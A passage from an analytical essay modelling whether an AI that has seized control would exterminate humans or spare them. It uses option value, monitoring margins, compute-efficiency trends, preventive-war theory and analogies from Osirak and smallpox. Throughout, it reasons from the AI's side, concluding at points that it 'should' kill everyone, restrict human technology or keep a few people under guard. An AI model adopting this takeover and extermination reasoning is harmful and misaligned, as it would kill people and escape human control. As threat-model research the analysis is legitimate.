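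Pindyck also found that more uncertainty can favour waiting. If the later damage could be $0 or $40 a ton, instead of $10 or $30, waiting would be better by $506 million. The worse bad case makes no difference, because the government would adopt the policy in that case anyway. The earlier example with humans worked the same way, since the AI could kill them before any large loss began. But this holds only if the decision-maker can still act after learning the bad news, and an AI that had already lost to a rival could not.

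Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, modeled an economy that chooses how much to pollute under both irreversibilities. If the clean-up policy is cheap, the economy should pollute more than it would if nothing were irreversible, because it can adopt the policy later. If the policy is expensive enough, the economy should pollute less from the start. With the figures they used to calibrate the model, it should pollute less. They concluded, against most earlier work, that ignoring irreversibility may lead to too much pollution.

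An AI could also choose how much human capability to tolerate. If it thought that humans might be very useful, it would expect to lose a lot by killing them later. On Pommeret and Prieur's reasoning, it should then limit their capability early, so that it never needs to kill them.

### The break-even risk

In the two-period example, sparing humans was worth 0.09 to the AI, but that figure left out any danger from them. Now let h be the chance that humans cause the AI a loss L while it waits, and let L be 1,000, or a hundred times what useful humans would be worth. Sparing them is then worth:

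0.09 − 1,000h

This is positive only if h is below 0.00009, or about 1 in 11,000. The threshold shrinks proportionally as the loss L grows. If L were a million, h would have to be below about 1 in 11 million.

Only risk that killing everyone would remove should count towards h. Trying to kill everyone is also dangerous, since people who saw it coming would have nothing to lose by fighting back. A secure AI would face little danger either way, and its decision would depend on the difference between the two risks. If waiting carried a risk of 1 in 5,000 and killing everyone carried a risk of 1 in 8,000, the difference would be about 1 in 13,000, and the AI should still spare them.

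One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* doubted that humans would add much risk, arguing that a superintelligence is far better than humanity at building the next superintelligence and so should worry about its own successors. The commenter thought AIs built by humans would matter only if intelligence soon reached a ceiling that kept the first AI from getting far ahead. Another reader replied that the AI could have more than one problem at a time.

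The reply is correct but incomplete. An AI with a 1% chance of losing control to its own successors would still get 99% of the benefit of removing a separate risk from humans. But the size of that separate risk depends on whether there is a ceiling on intelligence. If there is no ceiling, a rival that starts years later may never catch up. If there is one, the rival might become just as intelligent, although it would still have far fewer machines.

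### A race between two growth rates

Even a risk well below the threshold may not stay there. Let the AI's margin be the number of times stronger its monitoring is than it needs to be. At a margin of 1 the monitoring is only just adequate, and below that a dangerous project could succeed before the AI stopped it. Suppose that the margin starts at 1,000, and that human capability grows faster than monitoring by 0.5 a year in logarithmic terms. The margin then shrinks by about 39% a year. After t years it is:

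1,000 × e^(−0.5t)

The margin falls to 1 when t is ln(1,000)/0.5, or about 14 years. If monitoring grows as fast as human capability, the margin never runs out.

| How much faster human capability grows, per year | Starting margin of 1,000 | Starting margin of 1 million | Starting margin of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never runs out | Never runs out | Never runs out |
| 0.1 | 69 years | 138 years | 207 years |
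| 0.5 | 14 years | 28 years | 41 years |
| 2.3 (ten times faster) | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years |

Even a huge lead gives the AI surprisingly little time before humans catch up. Increasing the lead from a thousandfold to a millionfold only doubles that time, and the AI could achieve the same by halving the difference between the growth rates. This is the most persuasive part of the counterargument. The claim that a superintelligence would be far too powerful to fear humans is about its starting lead, which matters much less over a long period than which side is growing faster.

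But a shrinking margin limits how long the AI can safely wait without giving it a reason to kill everyone on the first day. In the example with a 14-year limit, it could wait about nine years and still have a margin of 10. That would probably be long enough to settle most questions about what humans are good for, though not what aliens might pay for them. So even if the counterargument's growth rates are correct, the AI could still defer the decision for a while.

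The AI would have to know its margin to use the time safely. The formula describes smooth growth, but a single discovery that made human projects a hundred times more capable would suddenly cut the margin from 50 to 0.5. An AI that thought such jumps were possible would have to keep a larger reserve and stop waiting sooner.

Monitoring also has to be quick enough. An AI is protected only if:

time to notice + time to respond < time the project needs to become dangerous

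The first two times run from the start of a hidden project. Nuclear warning systems must meet a similar condition. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, notes that some submarine-launched missiles arrive in under ten minutes, and that one false alert lasted six minutes before anyone discovered the error. That would leave less than four minutes to decide and respond. He also counts 3,703 low-level false alerts in the United States in a year and a half, or about seven a day. An AI that had to respond within minutes would have little time to check whether an alarm was real. It might kill everyone by mistake and lose the option it had been waiting to use.

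Software companies have recently failed a test of this kind. A report from October 2026, listed among Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* findings, describes how an AI model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000. The developers had noticed the flaws and written the fixes, but they could not deliver them in time. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.)

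### How quickly the means to build a rival are spreading

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, known as training compute. Better software and data let later developers reach the same capability with less compute. The faster this requirement falls, the smaller and quicker a dangerous project can be.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho put the fall at around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He acknowledges that the evidence is weak, because the estimates he collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year and companies rarely publish the data needed to narrow that range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares older estimates, which are lower. They imply that the requirement halves every six to eight months, a three- or fourfold fall each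 year.

The compute needed to build a rival AI may fall even faster, because humans would know that a superintelligence was possible and would be catching up with one that already existed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this catch-up rate from models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on a set of standard tests, it identifies the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, then measures how quickly the compute required fell. The weighted average is a 60-fold fall each year, and the median is 16-fold. The overall forecast for the following year was a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

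The results for individual scores ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold, and one commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this range as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter first blamed two unusually wasteful models, but withdrew that objection because the average without them was still 44-fold and the median was unchanged. Later models might also score well partly because their developers had tuned them to the tests. The commenter still forecast a fall of about thirteenfold over the next year, so the disagreement was mainly about how to measure the rate.

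If the computing needed to train a dangerous AI fell tenfold each year, the timing condition would quickly fail. Suppose a secret project's computers would need a year to train one. The same computers would need about five weeks if the project started a year later, less than four days if it started two years later, and about nine hours if it started three years later. An AI that took a week to notice and respond to such a project would be too slow after about 21 months. It would become too slow after nearly six years at the bottom of Ho's range, a twofold fall each year, and after about one year at the top.

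Capable models to start from are also becoming easier to get. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the files needed to run and modify them, so copies can remain on private computers whatever happens to the company. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It later measured a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar estimate of four to seven months from the UK AI Security Institute.

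*How far behind are open models* reports that open models trailed by more than this, at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. The lag is under a year on all these measures. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best performance from a year or less earlier.

If these trends held until a takeover, people would already own models less than a year behind the best public ones. Those models might be much further behind the AI that had taken over, since it could be an unreleased model and could have improved itself during the takeover. A lag of a few months is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. These figures make it plausible that many groups could try to build a rival, but they don't show that any rival could beat an AI that had started first.

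Some of today's progress would also stop. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, a method called distillation. Ho thinks that better data, some of it produced by other models, may account for most of the improvement. After a takeover, the strongest model would belong to the AI, which would be unlikely to let people train their own models on its output. One reader of the catch-up estimate made a related point about present-day regulation, that if cheap models depend on distillation, someone has to build an expensive one first.

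The AI's ability to monitor would grow too. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the AI's monitoring grew 4.6-fold a year, and people kept the same computers but used them ten times more efficiently each year, a margin of 1,000 would last about nine years. If human efficiency improved only threefold a year, the margin would grow instead. Both efficiency rates are within the published range, so we cannot tell from current evidence whether human capability would outgrow the AI's monitoring if the AI let it keep growing.

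### Limits on human technology

After a takeover, the AI would control the chip factories, power stations and laboratories, so it could keep its margin by slowing or stopping the growth of human capability as well as by watching humans more closely. The race model leaves out this option because it treats that growth as outside the AI's control.

An obvious first step for the AI would be to limit people's chips. What a project can achieve depends on its computing power multiplied by how efficiently it uses that power. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the AI would have to cut people's computing power by 90% a year to keep the product constant. A single cut to a millionth would offset six years of these gains. So a fixed limit on chips would only delay the problem, unless it also slowed the research that improves efficiency.

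There is good reason to think a shortage of hardware would slow a hidden AI project. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed past advances in AI software and found that the largest ones needed a great deal of compute to develop and test. People without it would struggle to make the next discovery and would gain less from those they already had. In a comparison Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Extrapolated to 10²³ calculations, the gain exceeds 20,000-fold, though Ho acknowledges that this is a very long extrapolation from small experiments. If Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* and similar work are right that a few designs whose gains grow with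 scale explain most past progress, a hidden project with little hardware would improve much more slowly than the headline rates suggest.

The AI could also wait for people's hardware to wear out. A ban on new graphics processors would leave people with few working machines within a decade. They would still know how to make more, and Hellman raises the same difficulty about nuclear disarmament, since humanity will always know how to build the weapons again. But people would have to rebuild the whole chip supply chain, and the AI would be running the factories.

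One commenter on Soares's post argued that destroying humanity's technology would be easier than killing every human, and that eight billion people without it could not build a rival superintelligence any time soon. The commenter conceded that most people would die anyway without global supply chains. Soares thought it unlikely that an AI would leave humanity alive at a permanently low level of technology. Shulman thought an AI could avoid imposing even that restriction while giving up little.

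These measures would make living humans less useful, both as producers and as subjects of study, but the loss may still be worth accepting. Suppose that useful humans would be worth 10 if they were free to develop technology but only 5 under strict limits, and that the chance of their being useful is 1% either way. Suppose also that free people would pose a risk of 1 in 10,000 and restricted people a risk of one in a million. With L at 1,000 and the same loss of 0.01 from keeping people alive, the AI's choices are:

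| What the AI does | Before counting risk | Expected loss from risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spares people and leaves them free | +0.09 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Spares people and restricts their technology | +0.04 | 0.001 | +0.039 |

An AI that considered only the first two choices would kill everyone. If it also considered the third, it would spare them, even though the limits halve what it might gain. Soares compares killing only with monitoring and omits this third choice.

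The AI's own growth might also slow. Phil Trammell warns in a July 2026 report, included in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of automated researchers could run into limits on how well they divide and recombine their work. So an AI couldn't count on its monitoring improving quickly forever. Limits on humans would also help, because the margin is safe as long as human capability grows no faster than monitoring, however slowly both grow.

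### How risk adds up

A small yearly risk can become a large one over a long wait. Hellman illustrates this with a revolver that has 600 chambers and one bullet. Someone who pulled the trigger once a day would have about a 5% chance of dying in the first month, but would almost certainly die eventually. Hellman calculates in *Rethinking National Security* that a 1-in-500 chance of world war each year adds up to nearly 15% over an 80-year lifetime, close to the odds in Russian roulette.

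By the same arithmetic, if humans had a one-in-a-million chance of defeating an AI each year, their chance over 1,000 years would be about 0.1%. But the yearly risk could change, and *Survivorship curves and existential risk* shows that survival follows a different curve when the risk rises or falls. If the risk started at one in a million and halved every year, the total risk would never exceed two in a million, however long the AI waited.

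| Yearly risk, starting at one in a million | Total over 1,000 years | Total over a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | About 0.1% | About 63% |
| Halves each year | Two in a million | Two in a million |

In the break-even example, with L at 1,000, the AI could accept a total risk of about 90 in a million. A constant risk of one in a million per year would reach that total in 90 years. If the risk started at that level and doubled every year, the total would pass the limit in the seventh year. If it halved every year, the total would never reach the limit. Whether the risk rises or falls depends largely on whether human capability or monitoring grows faster. For example, if the risk is inversely proportional to the AI's margin, it halves each year that the margin doubles.

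This matters most for the uses of humans that take longest to discover. On Matolcsi's estimate, an AI might wait 50 million years to meet aliens who would pay for living people. To keep the total risk over that wait below 90 in a million, a constant yearly risk would have to be under about 1 in 550 billion. An AI could justify waiting that long only if the yearly risk was practically zero or kept falling.

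The AI could decide each year whether to keep waiting by comparing the risk of one more year with what it expected to learn. If that risk were one in a million and L were 1,000, the expected loss from another year would be 0.001. The AI should stop waiting once the expected benefit of another year fell below that, even if the total risk so far had been small.

Pindyck's 1998 paper describes a model by Narain and Fisher in which a constant risk of a catastrophe that would destroy everything of value has the same effect as a higher discount rate. An AI facing a yearly risk of one in a million would therefore behave as though it were slightly impatient. Even so, it would lose 5,000 times as much, on average, from a year of that risk as from the expansion of the universe during a year's delay.

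The amount at stake could fall too. A rival built on Earth after 1,000 years would face an AI that had been spreading through space for most of that time. If the rival could seize only the Solar System, even certain defeat there would hardly matter to the first AI. The danger is greatest in the early years, when everything the AI owns is still close to Earth. That strengthens the case for strict limits at the start and weakens the case for killing people once the AI has spread.

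### A billion to one

While a rival could still take everything, the AI would have to be extremely safe to justify even a short wait. By Ord's figures, about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all is as bad as losing 20 galaxies for certain. If there were a 1% chance that humans would prove useful, they would have to be worth about 2,000 galaxies to make up for that risk. A month's delay would also lose the AI a quarter of a galaxy, which makes little difference.

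| What useful humans would be worth | Expected gain at a 1% chance, after a month's delay | Highest risk the AI should accept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 galaxies | 0.75 galaxies | 1 in 27 billion |
| 2,000 galaxies | About 20 galaxies | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million galaxies | About 10,000 galaxies | 1 in 2 million |

People could not measure risks this small with any confidence, and the AI might not be able to either. It would have to know that killing everyone was safer than restricting them, but an attempt at extermination could easily carry a risk of more than one in a billion. If the two risks were equal, even a small use for humans could be enough reason to spare them.

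But if killing humans were safer than sparing them by one part in a billion, payment from a rich alien civilisation might be the only use for humans that justified the risk of sparing them. An AI that expected nothing that valuable would do best to kill everyone.

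## What human decisions about rising threats show

Governments sometimes attack a weaker rival because they expect it to become stronger. Political scientists call this preventive war, and their explanation of it closely resembles the argument that an AI should kill humans before they can build a rival AI. The same theory also covers the danger that people might arm themselves because they could never trust the AI to leave them alone.

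### Why rational enemies fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational enemies should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions and asked what could stop leaders from reaching one. One obstacle is that each side knows its own strength and has reasons to bluff about it. Another is the commitment problem, which he used to explain preventive war. Both states would like the rising one to guarantee that it will not exploit its strength later, but both know that the guarantee will be worthless once that state is dominant (*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Political Violence at a Glance).

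Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Two sides divide a fixed amount of resources in every period. Let M₁(t) be what the rising side could expect to secure by fighting in period t, counting all later periods too, and let M₂(t) be the same for the declining side. B is the value of everything there is to divide, and δ is again the value of the next period relative to this one. The two sides will fight if:

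δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side of the inequality is how much power the rising party gains from one period to the next. The right side is the total loss the two parties would avoid by not fighting. War therefore breaks out when the shift in power is larger than that loss. The declining party wants compensation for giving up its present advantage, and the rising party cannot credibly offer enough, because it will never later accept less than it could get by fighting.

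Suppose the declining side has a 90% chance of winning a war today, and war destroys 20% of everything and gives the rest to the winner. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 72% of the total. If the declining side waits and its chance of winning falls to 50%, its rival can demand 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, in return for peace. That leaves the declining side 60%, so it attacks now. If its chance would fall only to 70%, the rival could demand just 24%. The declining side would then keep 76%, so it would not attack.

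For very patient sides, the condition reduces to:

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning, and d is the share of resources that war destroys. If d is 0.2, the declining side attacks when Δ is more than 0.25.

An early war leaves both sides worse off than a lasting deal would. In the first case, the rising side gets only 8% on average from the war. If it kept a promise to take 20% forever, the other side would keep 80% and both would be better off. But it would break the promise as soon as it could demand 40%.

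Sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones. In Powell's model, each piece of territory a state concedes strengthens its opponent. If the opponent's strength rises smoothly, the two sides keep adjusting the border and never fight. They may fight if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would make the opponent much stronger at once. An AI that gradually allowed people more technology would face a similar danger if one more step let them build a superintelligence.

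Powell also gives a reason for attacking that involves no shift in power. A country may be able to deter its enemy forever, but only by spending so much on arms that a war to remove the threat would be cheaper. If the two sides together spent 25% of their resources on arms every year and a war would destroy 20%, at least one of them would do better to attack. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government." The United States did not attack and kept paying for deterrence for decades.

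Soares makes an argument of the same form when he says that killing people would be easier than monitoring them. Given the earlier estimates of the resources guards would use, his argument applies best to an AI that has only just taken over.

### Promises that neither side could keep

After a takeover, humans would be a rising threat to the AI if their technology improved faster than its monitoring. Nobody could sign a treaty for all of humanity the way a government can for its country, and a single group that broke it might be enough to threaten the AI.

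The AI's enormous advantage makes this problem worse. States often keep the peace because war would ruin them, which in Powell's terms means that d is large. A secure AI could kill everyone and lose little besides whatever use it might have had for them. In one of the last section's examples, that loss was about 20 galaxies out of 20 billion, so d is one in a billion. The AI should then attack if it expects humans' chance of defeating it to rise by more than about one in a billion. A state that would lose a fifth of everything in a war can tolerate a far larger rise in its rival's chance of winning.

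The AI could not make a convincing promise to humans either. In the two-period example, it learns in 99 cases out of 100 that humans are useless, and then kills everyone. People who understood this would expect a 1% chance of surviving if they obeyed. A secret project to overthrow the AI would improve their chances if it had more than a 1% chance of success, even if failure meant that everyone died. So an AI that kept people alive only for their option value would give them a strong reason to attempt the overthrow it feared. It could try to hide its intentions, but people have already published the argument for deferral, which includes killing humans later.

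In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) warns that an AI might come to see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. He thinks other writers have neglected this danger because they concentrate on AIs that pursue their assigned goals in unexpected ways. The danger would be greater if people had good reason to threaten the AI, as they would here.

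In the original example, the AI would refuse to give up its option to kill, even if doing so removed all danger of revolt. But suppose that useless humans are only a slight burden, worth −0.001 instead of −1. Sparing humans for good is then worth:

0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 0.001 − 0.01 ≈ 0.089

Keeping the option to kill is still worth 0.09, only about 0.001 more than giving it up. If the AI would lose 1,000 in a successful revolt, it should give up the option whenever doing so would reduce the chance of one by more than about one in a million. The AI has more reason to give up the option when keeping people alive takes fewer resources.

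People would still have to believe the AI. It might rewrite its own code so that it could never harm them, as Matolcsi's deal requires, but they could hardly check the code of a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that nobody could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach no one would be left to bring a lawsuit.

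### Goldstein's analysis of war between AI and humanity

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, makes the most direct attempt to apply this theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). Goldstein considers AIs of roughly human ability that have not taken over. The AIs are the rising side, so humans might attack them before they become too strong. The AIs might expect this and attack first.

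He gives three reasons why such a war is more likely than one between human states. One is that AI power could grow very quickly, through larger training runs, abilities that appear suddenly, or AIs that improve themselves. Any settlement would soon be out of date, and humans could not trust an AI to keep to it.

He also expects each side to misjudge its chances of winning. Nobody has fought such a war before, AI capabilities are hard to measure, and many people may never believe a machine could defeat them. If a war would destroy 20% of everything and the two sides put their own chances at 70% and 60%, they would demand 56% and 48% of the total. Those demands add up to 104%, so no settlement could satisfy both.

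His last reason concerns limits on violence once a war has begun. Human enemies often stop at lines that both sides recognise, such as a coast or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, and each side spares the other's civilians partly to protect its own. An AI may have no civilians or cities, so humans would have nothing similar to spare in return.

A takeover reverses some of this, because the AI then has the advantage and may fear losing it. The AI would probably judge its own chances accurately, but people might overestimate theirs and attempt a hopeless revolt. After the AI put down the revolt, fear of reprisals would not stop it from killing everyone else. Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth, and a secure AI could do the same to human capabilities.

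Goldstein does not claim that his analysis covers this situation, since he excludes AIs dramatically stronger than humans. The stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap widens. A reader of the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected more broadly that the analysis assumes an AI capable of negotiating. The reader expected an AI disaster to be more like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can bargain with. This is a reasonable doubt about treaties, but it matters less for deferral, because an AI can decide without talking to humans that they might be useful alive.

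Goldstein's work with Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, shows more exactly what changes when an AI becomes secure. They model the relationship under present law, which treats AIs as property that their owners may delete. Each side can attack the other or ignore it:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
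| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The AI has two reasons to attack. It would avoid ending up with 0 if humans attacked, and it would gain the resources that humans now use, which raises its payoff from 3,000 to 5,000.

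A secure AI has already seized those resources, except the little it leaves for people to live on, and it expects any human attack to fail. Ignoring humans would therefore give it nearly 5,000 whatever they did, and the dilemma would disappear. The residual risk matters so much because the dilemma would return only if humans became able to attack successfully.

Salib and Goldstein want to avoid war by giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides gain more from years of trade than from fighting. They accept that this would not restrain an AI that could defeat humans with trivial losses and had no use for their labour. They write that if the first AIs that people consider for rights are that powerful, "We are dead either way." They also argue that only an extraordinarily powerful AI could win with so little loss, since people facing defeat could destroy the resources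 it wanted.

Thompson is more hopeful. He argues that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot move to a rival AI, and the AI cares little about the future. A secure AI in sole control meets the first two conditions, so people would have to rely on its concern for the future. As the earlier comparison showed, that concern protects people only while they produce something that machines cannot produce better.

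None of these models includes option value, the benefit of keeping humans alive in case they turn out to be useful later. Salib and Goldstein consider what the AI would lose by fighting and what it could gain from trade now, and both may shrink to almost nothing as it grows stronger. Option value can last longer. It may be a weak reason to spare humans, but the "dead either way" argument leaves it out.

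### Disarmament without promises

States face a commitment problem because no higher authority can hold them to their agreements. After a takeover, the AI would be that authority for humans. A state usually has to win a war before it can disarm its enemy, but a secure AI would already have won, so it could impose the limits on human technology discussed in the last section. These limits would keep Δ close to zero, and Powell's condition for war would then fail unless d was even smaller.

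Whether this works depends on what the AI can see. Political Violence at a Glance discusses work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm. If the stronger side can observe that decision, its threat to attack deters the weaker side from arming, and peace holds. If it cannot, the weaker side may try to arm in secret, and the stronger side may attack on suspicion, even when the weaker side is not arming. They also found that the more effective a preventive attack would be, the more likely the stronger side is to use it against a target that is not arming.

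That last result is bad news for people living under an AI that could certainly kill them all. If its monitoring was merely good, the AI might kill people who had obeyed every order. With nearly perfect monitoring, it would not need their promises and would rarely have to carry out its threats.

Enforced disarmament also protects only the AI. It leaves humans with no protection if the AI later decides that they are useless.

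### China's nuclear programme, 1963–1964

In the early 1960s, the United States expected China to build a nuclear weapon within a few years. President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing the Chinese programme or sabotaging it with covert paramilitary operations, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research group that publishes declassified documents. American officials also discussed preventive action with Taiwan. Historians disagree about how far Kennedy was prepared to go. When he sent Averell Harriman to Moscow in July 1963, he may have wanted to explore joint military action with the Soviet Union or may have had no specific plan.

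In October 1963, State Department analysts concluded that a nuclear bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its own territory. But they judged that even intercontinental missiles would not remove the basic imbalance between China and the United States, and that a Chinese bomb need not restrict how the United States responded to aggression in Asia. They expected much the same border conflicts and revolutionary wars as before, and recommended no change in policy. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received their study favourably, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017).

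In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities. China tested its first atomic bomb on October 16, although American intelligence had estimated in August that it probably would not do so before the end of the year. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967. The two countries have never fought a nuclear war.

This decision fits Powell's theory quite well because the analysts expected only a small shift in power, and a war with China could have been very destructive. It shows that a much stronger state can let a rival arm itself when it expects to remain much stronger. It also shows the other half of the commitment problem, since China wanted the bomb partly because it feared an American attack.

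The American decision not to attack China's nuclear program gives less reassurance about an AI. The United States could survive being wrong, because it could still deter China after the test, but an AI that allowed humans to build a stronger superintelligence might lose everything. American leaders also had to consider Soviet retaliation, their allies and public opinion, none of which would restrain a secure AI. But they could not inspect or take control of Chinese laboratories. A secure AI could do both to human laboratories, so it would have a better alternative to killing than they had. One peaceful outcome also does not prove that the risk was small.

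### The Osirak reactor, 1981

Israel made the opposite choice about Iraq. On June 7, 1981, its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The Israeli government feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Goldstein cites the attack as an example of a state trying to prevent a shift in power.

Researchers still disagree about whether the attack worked. Its defenders point out that Iraq lost its plutonium route and still had no bomb ten years later. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used new Iraqi sources in a 2011 history, found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Though very inefficient, that programme had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear capability by 1991.

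If she is right, the attack slowed Iraq's technical progress but strengthened its motive to build a weapon. It also made the programme harder to monitor, because international inspectors had been visiting Osirak. Similarly, if an AI destroyed one dangerous laboratory and left people otherwise free, they could conclude that they needed a weapon and had to hide it.

This case can support the counterargument, because half-measures may be worse than either leaving people alone or killing them all. But Israel did not control Iraq. Its attack left the government, the scientists and the oil revenue in place, and Israel could not search the country afterwards. A secure AI could attack and then occupy the territory permanently.

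After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors found its secret nuclear programme and dismantled it. This enforced disarmament did not require killing the scientists, but foreign governments could not be sure that it had worked. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, partly because they believed that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons, and found no active nuclear programme. Debs and Monteiro use this war to illustrate how suspicion can lead a strong state to attack a target that is not arming. An AI would presumably have far better information than the inspectors, but it would also need far greater certainty if it could accept only a one-in-a-billion risk.

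### The last stocks of smallpox virus

Smallpox is the clearest case of people postponing an extermination because it would be final. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, declared in 1980 that the disease no longer existed in nature. Laboratories later destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only two sites officially held the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 1996 the Assembly recommended destroying these stocks in June 1999. In 1999 it postponed the destruction to no later than 2002, and in 2002 it allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for further research. It set no new date then, or when it discussed the question again in 2007, 2011 and 2014.

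Supporters of destroying the smallpox stocks feared an accident or a theft. In 1978, the year after the last natural case, smallpox killed a woman who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England. Supporters of keeping the stocks wanted to use them to develop tests, vaccines and drugs in case somebody had secretly kept the virus. They argued that the Assembly could always destroy the stocks later but could not bring them back. Scientists have since shown that they can recreate related viruses, which weakens this argument by making destruction less final, much as stored copies of humans would weaken the case for keeping humans alive.

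The Assembly's choice has the same structure as the AI's. Destroying the stocks can't be undone and would rule out any future use of them, but keeping them carries a small chance of disaster for as long as they exist. The case shows that decision-makers can put off an irreversible act for decades, even after agreeing in principle to carry it out. Each delay sacrificed little and let the Assembly make the same choice at its next meeting.

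But option value may not explain all of the delay. The Assembly's members disagreed, and the two countries that held the virus had more influence than most over what happened to it. A single AI would not have to wait for a consensus. The virus is also much easier to guard than people would be, since it cannot plan an escape or learn from a failed one. Even so, in 2014 workers at a US government laboratory in Maryland found unrecorded vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and some still contained live virus.

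Another difference is that people had already wiped out smallpox everywhere outside laboratories by the time the World Health Assembly began to postpone destroying the remaining virus stocks. They kept only as much as they thought research might need. An AI that followed this example would kill nearly everyone and keep a few thousand people under guard.
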